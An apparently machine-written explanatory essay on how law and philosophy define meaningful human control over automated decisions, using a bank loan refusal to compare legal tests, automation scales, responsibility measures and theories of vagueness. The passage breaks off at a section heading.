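# Drawing the line for meaningful human control when people and AI both contribute

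## Yes-or-no rules for work that people and AI share

Meaningful human control is enough human control to serve the purpose of the rule that requires it. Campaigners first used the phrase in the 2010s, to talk about weapons, and lawmakers now make similar demands of organisations that use software to make decisions about people. Copyright law raises a related question when a court has to decide whether a person wrote a work. Such rules usually allow only a yes or a no, but the human share of the work can range from nearly all of it to a single click.

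A loan application shows the range. A bank's AI system recommends refusing the loan, and an employee signs the refusal. At one end, the employee studies the file for 600 seconds, checks the recommendation against the applicant's payslips and bank statements, and has the power to grant the loan after all. At the other end, the employee clicks "confirm" after one second. Other employees take 5 seconds, or 40, or four minutes. The applicant gets the same letter with the same signature every time. (Seconds are only a convenient stand-in here. An employee who reads for ten minutes but may not overrule the system changes nothing.)

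UK data protection law treats a decision as either solely automated or not. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which amended the UK's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision significant enough for these provisions. A long review by an employee would count as meaningful involvement, while a one-second click would not. A 40-second review must also be classed as one or the other, because the law has no third category.

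The consequences of the label depend on the field:

- **Copyright.** In most countries a work without a human author has no copyright, so anyone may copy it.
- **Data protection.** In the UK, a person subject to a significant, solely automated decision is entitled to information about it, to make representations, to contest it and to have a human step in, while EU law prohibits most such decisions outright.
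- **Armed conflict.** The label settles whether a weapon counts as autonomous, and so whether the special limits that states are now drafting would cover it.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million, partly because it found that Uber's suspensions of drivers' accounts were fully automated, the European Data Protection Board reported in October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine also covered poor information to drivers, and Uber has appealed. The rules for weapons are much less settled. In November 2026 states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding.

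### Thresholds, rules and standards

A binary rule has only two outcomes, such as "automated" and "not automated". Its threshold is the point on a scale where the outcome changes. Speed limits and voting ages work this way, and few people object to speed limits on the grounds that speed is a matter of degree.

Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of a standard. With a rule, the lawmaker fixes the test in advance, for example by requiring the employee to keep the file open for at least 30 seconds. A standard, such as a requirement to spend a reasonable time on the file, leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides each case. Both are binary, since the bank either complied or did not.

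"Meaningful human involvement" is a standard with two outcomes. The 2025 Act lets the Secretary of State make this standard more precise through regulations that specify cases in which there is or is not meaningful involvement. If regulations set a 30-second minimum for each file, the bank would know exactly what was required, but it could comply by telling staff to leave every file open for 31 seconds, even if they didn't read it.

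### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system's output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it.

The bank could run its refusals in any of these ways. The employee is in the loop if the letter waits for their signature, and on the loop if it goes out at five o'clock unless they stop it. The ICO's draft guidance gives an example of the remaining arrangement, in which a bank's system raises credit limits in real time and no one looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome.

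In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial image of being "in" or "on" the loop with a test of cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent or change it. They call the first position a gate and the second a switch. An employee who goes home early therefore holds up every refusal when in the loop, but lets every refusal through when on the loop.

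Baum and Laux also divide the switch by timing. A supervisor who reads last week's refusals every Monday cannot stop letters already sent, but can change how the system treats later applicants. They count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, so the line between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" depends on whether the question concerns one applicant or all applicants over time.

Their test gives an awkward result for the loan. A compulsory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, so the employee who clicks after one second is as fully in the loop as the one who reads for ten minutes. In the older engineering literature, by contrast, "out of the loop" often meant that operators had lost track of what the system was doing, whatever their formal position. In that sense, the employee who clicks after one second is out of the loop.

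This ambiguity is one reason why Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, want writers to use the "human in the loop" metaphor far less. They argue that it came from the remote control of robots, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. A lending decision has no such return path. They say that the phrase now serves mainly to reassure, much as "green" labels do for polluting products, and that rules which exempt any system with a human in it give companies a reason to use the phrase without saying what the human does. The criticism is fair in the loan example, since the phrase is true of both employees and the applicant can't learn from it which of them handled the file. Baum and Laux's version withstands the criticism only because they use "in the loop" to describe a causal position, without implying anything about the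 quality of the review.

The line for meaningful human control is likely to shift. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that nearly all interviewees agreed a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected people to move to being on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. One interviewee, who worked in defence surveillance, said national law was what kept a human responsible for lethal decisions, and expected that law to change quickly in an active conflict.

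### Scales of automation

Engineers graded how people and machines share control long before the current rules. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale from full human control to full computer control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the form that most writers now use. The table paraphrases that form and adds the loan.

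| Level | What the computer does | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The employee decides from a paper file |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows "refuse" and "lend less" |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends refusal; the employee writes the letter |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The letter goes when the employee clicks |
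| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter goes at five o'clock unless the employee stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The employee gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The employee can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own criteria call for it | The employee sees the refusals that the software flags |
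| 10 | Acts alone | No employee sees the refusal |

The idea of intermediate levels spread slowly. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the traditional approach was still to give each task either to the human or to the machine, and researchers had only more recently discussed the levels between as a way of keeping operators involved. Automation is now usually described in degrees. The US National Academies, in *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020), define the level of automation as the degree to which a task is automated. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 publications on the EU's AI Act and related questions, also treats automation as a spectrum, but sorts it under two headings, in the loop and on the loop.

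Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 on the graded scale looks like all the others, but it changes the person's role from approving the system's actions to being able to stop them. A lawmaker who wanted a yes-or-no rule based on a real difference could put the threshold there, and would rarely have trouble telling which side a system was on.

The UK's test for solely automated decisions draws the line in a different place from the scale. The scale grades how much authority the machine has, not how well the person uses the authority that remains. It therefore puts both versions of the loan, the 600-second review and the one-second click, at level 5, where the letter goes out when the employee approves it. The law separates these two cases, even though it has only two labels and the scale has many grades.

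### Three questions behind one label

People who dispute whether a decision was "really" human tend to confuse three questions: what the rule measures, where on that measure the line is drawn, and who must prove which side of the line a case is on.

The 2025 Act measures human involvement in two ways within a single section. For most organisations, a decision is "solely automated" if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The tests differ in more than strictness, because the first depends on what the person did and the second on what the person could have done. If an intelligence officer clicked through recommendations at one a second, the decisions would not be entirely automated, because the officer had the opportunity to intervene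 each time. The bank's refusals at the same pace would be solely automated.

A measure also has to specify whose contribution counts, and when. The ICO's draft guidance excludes people who only designed or built the system, because they acted long before anyone applied for a loan. Similarly, under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts on autonomous weapons, a weapon can still be autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Under both drafts, setting the criteria in advance is not enough to stop a case from counting as automated.

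Definitions of weapons also show that two rules can use the same measure but set different thresholds. The experts' draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. A US Senate bill published on govinfo uses "identify, select, or engage". If the measure is the number of these functions that the machine performs alone, the threshold is three in the draft and one in the bill. A weapon that found and classified targets by itself, but left a person to choose among them and fire, would meet only the bill's definition.

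The lawyer Aurel Sari, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), recounts that the experts dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. In Sari's view, people and machines share each of the functions these verbs describe. Even for a weapon that picks its own target, people have already chosen the category of target, built the profile that the sensors match and fixed how close the match must be. Sari therefore thinks the argument about verbs came too early. If that is right, the experts were debating where to set a threshold before they had agreed on what it should measure.

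The loan has the opposite difficulty. Seconds are easy to count, but no single second between 1 and 600 seems to turn a token click into a review. Philosophers use cases like this to build the sorites argument, a chain of steps each too small to matter.

Even when everyone agrees on what to measure and where to set the threshold, a case can depend on what can be proved. The ICO describes this problem in *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports its findings on automated recruitment. Most employers believed that their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The evidence suggested otherwise, and the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. In one case study, a manager reads the applications that the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before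 rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the same manager may have properly reviewed the green applications on the same screen.

A rejected loan applicant would struggle to prove any of this. The signature looks the same whether the review took one second or 600, and only the bank can know how long the file was open or how often its staff disagree with the system. If the applicant has to prove that the review was a token one, the bank will usually keep the label "not automated" by saying nothing, whereas missing records count against the bank if it has to prove that the review was real. Data protection law is closer to the second approach, because it makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply. The ICO's draft accordingly tells them to record how the human was involved in each decision.

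## Contribution, control and responsibility, and how each is measured

A rule about human involvement can measure a person's causal contribution, their control or their responsibility. Causal contribution is the difference someone's actions made to an outcome. Control is the power to steer the outcome, so that it would have been different if there had been good reason to change it. Responsibility concerns who has to answer for the outcome afterwards.

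A lender who reads a file, decides against the loan and writes the letter contributes to the decision, controls it and is responsible for it. When software is involved, a person may have one of these without the others. A credit manager who sets every parameter of the lending system, from the minimum income to the weight of a missed payment, and then goes away for a month has contributed to every refusal in that month but cannot stop any of them. A supervisor who can cancel any refusal but never does has control without contributing, because the letters would have been the same without the supervisor. An employee who studies every file for ten minutes and always agrees with the system also leaves the outcomes unchanged, despite the effort. Whether that employee had any control depends on what they would have done with a bad recommendation, which can't be determined from the timesheets or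 the letters.

A person's responsibility may not match their contribution or control. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility (the duties an organisation assigns to someone) from causal responsibility (that person's actual influence on the outcome). For example, a bank could hold an employee responsible for every loan refusal while giving them no authority to grant a loan. Researchers call this a responsibility-authority double bind.

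Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides moral responsibility into accountability (who deserves the blame), answerability (who can explain the decision) and attributability (whose values the decision expresses). In an example from earlier work, an HR executive called Herbert rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it is fair and cannot see its reasoning. Although Herbert made the decision to reject April, Kozlovski concludes that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of these senses, because he did not know about it, cannot explain it and does not share the values behind it.

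### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an influential philosophical account of what makes control meaningful. It argues that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on. A large causal contribution may not be enough either, if the person misunderstands what the system can do or is in no state to respond to events.

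Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In this theory, people control an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot go out, does not meet the first requirement. Someone who acts because of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the process is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and the machine as one decision-making process and apply versions of both requirements to it.

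The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The counterfactual test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A lending system could have the same fault if it had learned to refuse applicants from certain postcodes. It might predict most defaults correctly and still refuse a solvent applicant who had just moved to one of those postcodes.

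The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. For example, a driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink before driving.

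The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets it. The programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A bank would have the same problem if its engineers saw refusals as the branch's responsibility and the branch trusted the software too much.

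On this account, the credit manager who sets the parameters and leaves may still have meaningful control, because neither condition requires anyone to be near the system when it acts. The ICO's draft guidance suggests otherwise, since it does not count people who only designed or built the system. The draft is about whether anyone took part in the decision about this applicant, while the philosophical account is about whether the system as a whole remains under human direction.

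A decision made under meaningful control can also be a bad one. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame.

Neither tracking nor tracing has a set threshold. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree that increases as a system's behaviour varies more closely with its controllers' reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone may have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. For tracing, Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) reports an earlier attempt to score automated vehicles by assessing how far each person connected with the vehicle can exert meaningful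 control. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential, with tracing appearing in 17 of the publications it covered and tracking in 12.

### When reasons leave the choice open

Tracking seems to assume that weighing the relevant reasons will show what the system should do. Kozlovski objects that it often does not. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may find that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice, and it obviously wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and lists business loans among the decisions where it matters.

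Suppose the bank can fund only one business, either a bakery with small, steady profits or a workshop that could employ forty people but could also fail within a year. A system can always produce an answer by giving every reason a numerical weight. One proposal orders reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour, so that a program can apply a fixed rule when they conflict. Kozlovski replies that this requires a common unit that may not exist. An officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, and no calculation will identify the best response.

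The objection also affects tracing. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A because of A's age, the doctor can repeat that reason to patient B's family but cannot say why it outweighed the reasons in favour of B. The doctor therefore cannot fully answer for the choice.

This is a serious problem for any version of tracking that requires the system to find the best option. It is much less serious for a weaker version, which requires only that the system stay within the options that good reasons permit. Kozlovski concedes something similar about accountability, where the main concern is to rule out decisions made for bad reasons. But the weaker version doesn't settle who makes the final choice. Kozlovski suggests, among other things, that systems detect these cases and pass them to a person. The employee might then need only a few seconds to pick the bakery, the one part of the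 decision that the reasons had left open.

### Where in the process a person can act

Baum and Laux call a person's involvement constitutive at a gate, where there is no output without them, and corrective at a switch. Both terms describe the person's role in the process as a whole, and their part in a single outcome can differ. If the supervisor steps in once and turns a refusal into a loan, that loan could not have happened without the supervisor, even though every other letter could have gone out without them.

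Baum and Laux also consider the watcher who never steps in. This person makes no causal difference to any particular output but would have vetoed a defective one, and Baum and Laux regard such readiness as a large part of effective oversight. The supervisor at the bank therefore has real control with no visible effect, provided they are paying attention and would act on what they saw. For the absent credit manager, it depends on what happens after the month away. Setting limits in advance counts as corrective if the manager can inspect the results and revise the limits, but a choice that nobody can revisit is part of the design.

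A person's position in the process does not determine whether their judgement is independent of the machine. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside separate legal reasoning, with a hospital doctor who has learned to sense which patients are in danger over years of working with an early-warning system. The doctor can still override the alarms, but is less able to notice what the system misses. Similarly, an employee who had learned lending entirely from the bank system's recommendations might agree with them sincerely, after careful thought, and still be a poor check on the system.

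Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, grade human involvement using oracle machines, a tool from the mathematical theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source, here a person, and continues with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, not counting the option of stopping the program with no output. The method gives three grades, which the table applies to the loan.

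| Grade | Real queries | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The employee can let the refusal go or halt it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The employee chooses between refusing and lending |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | The system asks about a gap in the applicant's income, recalculates and asks again |

Each grade corresponds to a standard mathematical notion. In trivial monitoring, the program computes its result without the person. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole problem into a single question for the person and returns the answer as its output. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the program can query the person as many times as necessary.

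The two classifications differ on compulsory sign-off. If the employee must approve each refusal but can only approve or halt it, Baum and Laux class the employee as constitutive, the strongest causal position in their scheme. Chiodo and colleagues class the same arrangement as trivial monitoring, their lowest grade. Each is right by its own criteria, because the employee can stop the output but cannot change it. The second description is more useful to the applicant, because halting a refusal does not grant the loan.

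Counting queries can also mislead because, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, a program could replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 2^20 (just over a million) options. The two designs are equivalent in theory, but a person can manage only the twenty questions. More queries reveal more of what the program is doing, but they make it harder to say afterwards which answer led to a bad result.

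A fatal crash in 2018 shows how widely responsibility and control can differ. An Uber test car, driving itself with an employee at the wheel, struck and killed a pedestrian. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, which is about human reaction time. The driver was nevertheless held criminally and civilly liable. Chiodo and colleagues class the arrangement as trivial monitoring, which seems a little harsh, since the driver could steer the car as well as stop it. The driver had also been looking down for about six seconds, and someone watching the road might have braked without any warning.

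### How close an act came to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to measure a person's degree of responsibility for the outcome of a single past event. The score is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the person's act decisive. Someone whose act was not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive without any other vote changing, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6 to 5, before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

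At the bank, if a refusal cannot go out without the employee's signature, the employee's degree of responsibility is 1, whether they took one second or 600. If the bank replaced the employee with a panel of three that decided by majority, and all three voted to refuse, each would score 1/2, because one of the others would have had to switch before a member's vote became decisive. The bank could therefore halve everyone's degree of responsibility by adding staff, even if all three voted after one second.

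Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected their act to carry, given what they knew or ought to have known. If only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman who holds it has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame for Herbert, the HR executive, would depend on how likely he should have thought it was that the hiring system was biased. The two measures leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person, and Chockler and Halpern do not present them as a full account of moral responsibility.

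The result also depends on which changes the analyst allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters on the winning side, one with 1,000 votes and the other with one. If the first voter can split their votes, one change (500 each way) makes the second voter's vote decisive, so the second voter scores 1/2. The score depends on the number of changes, not on how large or likely they are.

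### The human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer argue that a measure of this kind is of little use to someone designing a system, because it looks back at one event in which everything is known. They want the average human contribution over many future decisions, and they use entropy to calculate it. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. They define the human share as

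H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the outcome and Y stands for all the automation's variables: the information it took in, its analysis and its recommendation. The top line is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome for someone who knows all of Y. The bottom line is the uncertainty for someone who knows none of it. If the machine's variables settle the outcome completely, the share is 0. If they are no help in predicting it, the share is 1.

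Suppose the bank's system recommends refusing half of all applicants and giving the other half a loan. The employee follows the recommendation except in 2% of cases, chosen at random, where they do the opposite. Half the applicants still get a refusal, so the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome with 98% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98), or about 0.14 bits. Dividing this by 1 bit gives a human share of about 0.14.

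The same calculation gives the share for other reviewers of the same system.

| Recommendations reversed at random | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 1 |
| 98% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0 |

An employee who tosses a coin for every applicant gets the highest possible score, because the model assumes no random noise inside the system and so attributes to the person everything that the machine's variables cannot predict. The score is absurd as a measure of judgement but less so as a measure of responsibility, since, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, someone who settles an important matter with a coin still has to answer for the result. The bottom row shows a stranger result, in which an employee who reverses every recommendation changes every outcome but scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision.

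The table assumes that nobody can predict which recommendations the employee will reverse. If the employee granted a loan to every applicant with a second income, and the system already held that information, the system's variables would determine every outcome. The share would then fall to 0, however many refusals the employee had overturned. The formula measures only the information that people add to what the machine has, not whether they make better use of the same information.

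Even a careful operator can have a low share. Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who decides whether to attack. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the classifier is and has some independent information. Sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from other objects. When the classifier is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the human share drops below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to 0. The share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about how serious each kind of mistake is, because the operator then has reason to rely on the classifier less. The model ignores time, so it gives the same score whether the operator must approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it.

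A bank with an excellent system and a sensible reviewer could therefore have the same score as a bank whose employee clicks through after one second. Override rates, which are often used as evidence about human review, have the same limitation. The score also doesn't measure what is at stake. An employee who reversed one recommendation in 10,000 would have a share of about 0.0015, even if that reversal kept a family from losing its home.

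Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". The calculation supports "misleading", because it shows that a person can have the final say in every case and still have little influence on the pattern of outcomes. It doesn't establish "futile", since a rare veto can be worth having. Given enough decisions and stable behaviour, the share can show how closely the outcomes follow the machine. If it is near 0 and the employee's job description makes them wholly responsible for refusals, the bank has given them responsibility that does not match their influence.

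### The human share of a text

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar measure for writing, which compares how surprising a text is to a language model with and without the person's input. Suppose a poem carries 1,000 bits of information when the model has no prompt and 200 bits when it has the person's prompt. The prompt accounts for the other 800 bits, so the human contribution is 800/1,000, or 80%.

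Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They gave language models either a complete human text to polish or only a summary, a title or a subject. The measured human contribution fell as the input became less detailed. In two examples from real conversations with ChatGPT, a request to edit a text scored 92.86% and a request for creative writing scored 16.14%.

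They also asked people which of two texts contained more human contribution, and the measure's ranking matched their answers in 95.93% of 1,500 comparisons. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the comparisons included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements involved pairs less than 0.2 apart. The measure is therefore least reliable for texts with similar scores, which is where a threshold would most depend on it.

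This formula credits the person with what their input makes predictable, whereas Douer and Meyer's credits the person with what the machine leaves unpredictable. Both can give high scores for noise. Under this formula, a user who typed a page of random letters and asked the model to repeat them would score close to 100%. So would a user who pasted in someone else's poem and asked for the spelling to be corrected, because the formula counts whatever is in the prompt as that user's contribution. Xie and colleagues warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and say that the measure does not judge authorship. They add that it can miss creative work done after the text is generated, such as selecting and editing.

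### Why there may be no single ranking

In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) argues that no single scale can capture the relevant differences between AI-assisted texts. An AI system may have written every sentence of a text that a person then reviewed in full. Another text may come with a complete record of prompts and drafts even though nobody checked the text properly. Xexéo therefore proposes describing a text under separate headings, including how it was generated, how it was evaluated, who controlled the process and whether others can trace it.

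Human review of decisions has the same difficulty. Reviewers differ in how much time, knowledge and authority they have and in how much their review affects the decision, and a reviewer can rank high on one of these and low on another. Suppose the bank employs three reviewers, all with full authority to grant loans.

| Reviewer | Time per file | Lending experience | Recommendations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
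| Asha | 600 seconds | 1 year | 2% |
| Ben | 240 seconds | 12 years | 1% |
| Carla | 40 seconds | 5 years | 6% |

No reviewer is ahead on every measure. Comparing reviewers in pairs by who wins more measures doesn't rank them either, because Asha beats Ben on time and effect, Ben beats Carla on time and experience, and Carla beats Asha on experience and effect. A weighted total would rank them, but the order would depend on the weights. Someone would have to decide how many seconds of reading are worth a year of experience, and Kozlovski doubts that such a common unit exists.

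The other dimensions matter only if the person has authority, and no amount of extra time makes up for lacking it. Authority therefore does not fit into a weighted total.

The purpose of the rule can narrow the choice of measure. If the aim is to catch the software's mistakes, the reviewer's experience and authority matter most. If the aim is to ensure that someone can explain a refusal to the applicant, time spent on the file matters more. A copyright rule would give weight to control over the wording, since that control can be a sign of authorship.

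A yes-or-no rule can set a minimum for each dimension and accept any review that meets every minimum, so it does not need a complete ranking. If the bank required full authority, 60 seconds per file and two years' experience, only Ben would qualify, although he changes the fewest recommendations. If the bank lowered the time requirement to 30 seconds, Carla would also qualify.

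## Vague terms in law and the argument from small steps

A term is vague if it has borderline cases, which it neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. "Meaningful" is vague. People could know everything about the 40-second review of the loan file and still hesitate over whether it counts as meaningful.

Some cases look borderline only because nobody has checked the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. People cannot tell by looking at him, but his mother can calculate his body mass index. An absolute borderline case is one that no inquiry could settle. Many doubtful reviews at the bank are like the boy's case, because the computer logs would show whether the employee opened the payslips. The reviews that stay doubtful after everyone has read the logs are the hard ones for law.

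Philosophers study such cases through the sorites argument, which they usually credit to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to destroy it, yet someone who keeps going will end up with no heap. The loan version compares reviews by one employee, with the same file and the same authority, that differ only in length:

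1. A careful review of 600 seconds is meaningful.
2. If a review of any given length is meaningful, a review one second shorter is meaningful too.
3. Therefore a review of one second is meaningful.

Getting from 600 seconds to one takes 599 applications of the second premise. A bank that shortened its reviews by a second a week could defend every cut this way, but after about eleven and a half years its staff would be clicking through each review in one second.

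The argument also works in reverse. A one-second review is not meaningful, and one more second never makes the difference, so a 600-second review is not meaningful either. The bank's lawyer would want the first version and the applicant's lawyer the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that anyone who accepts both versions has to accept a contradiction.

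The second premise is the obvious one to doubt. The logician George Boolos observed that a premise of this kind implies absurd statements as well as plausible ones. Here it implies that if 600 seconds is enough, then so is one. But if the premise is false, ordinary logic implies that some exact number of seconds is enough and one second less is not, which is also hard to believe.

### Four replies and what a judge could do with them

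Epistemicists think "meaningful" has a sharp threshold, perhaps at 47 seconds, and that vagueness is just ignorance of where it lies. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, holds that how people use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody could know the whole pattern of use or work out the boundary from it. Williamson (2016) grants that the idea that removing one grain could turn a heap into something that isn't a heap "seems ridiculous".

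Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. If the threshold is 47 seconds, an employee who judges that 47 seconds is enough is right only by luck, because the same employee would have judged 46 seconds to be enough. People can know that a review is long enough only when it is well above the threshold. On this view, the 40-second case has a correct answer that the judge cannot find, and a prudent bank should keep its reviews well above the doubtful range.

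According to Asgeirsson, in *A Puzzle About Vagueness, Knowability, and Judicial Discretion*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz has held both that there are no unknowable reasons and that officials may decide either way when it is indeterminate whether the law's wording applies. Asgeirsson argues that these two claims are in deep tension.

Supervaluationists, following work by Kit Fine in 1975, hold that speakers haven't settled on an exact threshold and that several thresholds would each be an acceptable way to make the word precise. Suppose these run from 20 seconds to 120. The 600-second review counts as meaningful on all of them, so the statement that it was meaningful is true. The 40-second review counts as meaningful on some but not others, so the statement that it was meaningful is neither true nor false. The second premise of the sorites is false, because on each acceptable threshold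 one second makes the difference between a meaningful review and one that is not. Critics object that the theory makes it true that some second is decisive, but not true of any particular second that it is the decisive one.

This theory gives a judge some freedom but requires consistency. A judge who accepts a 40-second review must also accept a 50-second one if nothing else differs, because no acceptable threshold would include the shorter review and exclude the longer one.

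A third group holds that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose the truth of "this review was meaningful" is 0 at 10 seconds and rises evenly to 1 at 110 seconds, so that each second adds 0.01. The step "if a 60-second review was meaningful, so was a 59-second one" is then true to degree 0.99, as is every other one-second step in that range, but a hundred losses of 0.01 add up to the difference between completely true and completely false. This explains well why the argument is so persuasive.

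The theory also gives odd results for contradictions. Suppose the statement that a 40-second review was meaningful is true to degree 0.3, and the statement that it was not is true to degree 0.7. Under the usual rule, two statements joined by "and" are together only as true as the less true of them. So "the review was meaningful and it was not" is true to degree 0.3, although it is a contradiction. A judge also has to rule yes or no, and cannot stop at 0.3. Counting everything above 0.5 as meaningful would bring back a sharp line, at 60 seconds.

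Contextualists think that a vague word's application shifts with the situation, including the situation of someone working through the series. An auditor might go through the bank's reviews from longest to shortest, accept every review down to 45 seconds, reject the one at 44, and then decide, looking back, that those from 45 to 50 were not good enough either. The auditor never treats two neighbouring reviews differently from a single point of view. Diana Raffman proposed an explanation of this kind in 1994. Critics replied that it explains people's behaviour but does not address the logical puzzle.

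The context of a case can help a judge more directly. A review that is long enough for a £200 overdraft may be too short for a mortgage. But even among mortgage reviews, some will be borderline. In later work, Raffman argued that a vague word can permissibly stop applying at several places, even within one context. On this view, one tribunal could draw the line at 35 seconds and another at 45 without either misusing the word.

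None of the four replies settles which side of the line the 40-second review falls on. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer, whom Silk quotes, set out a theory of vagueness and concluded that such theories have no implications for legal theory. That goes slightly too far, because the replies disagree about whether a judge who decides a borderline case is looking for an existing answer or supplying one, and this affects what the judge can honestly tell the losing side.

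### The borderline region has no sharp edge

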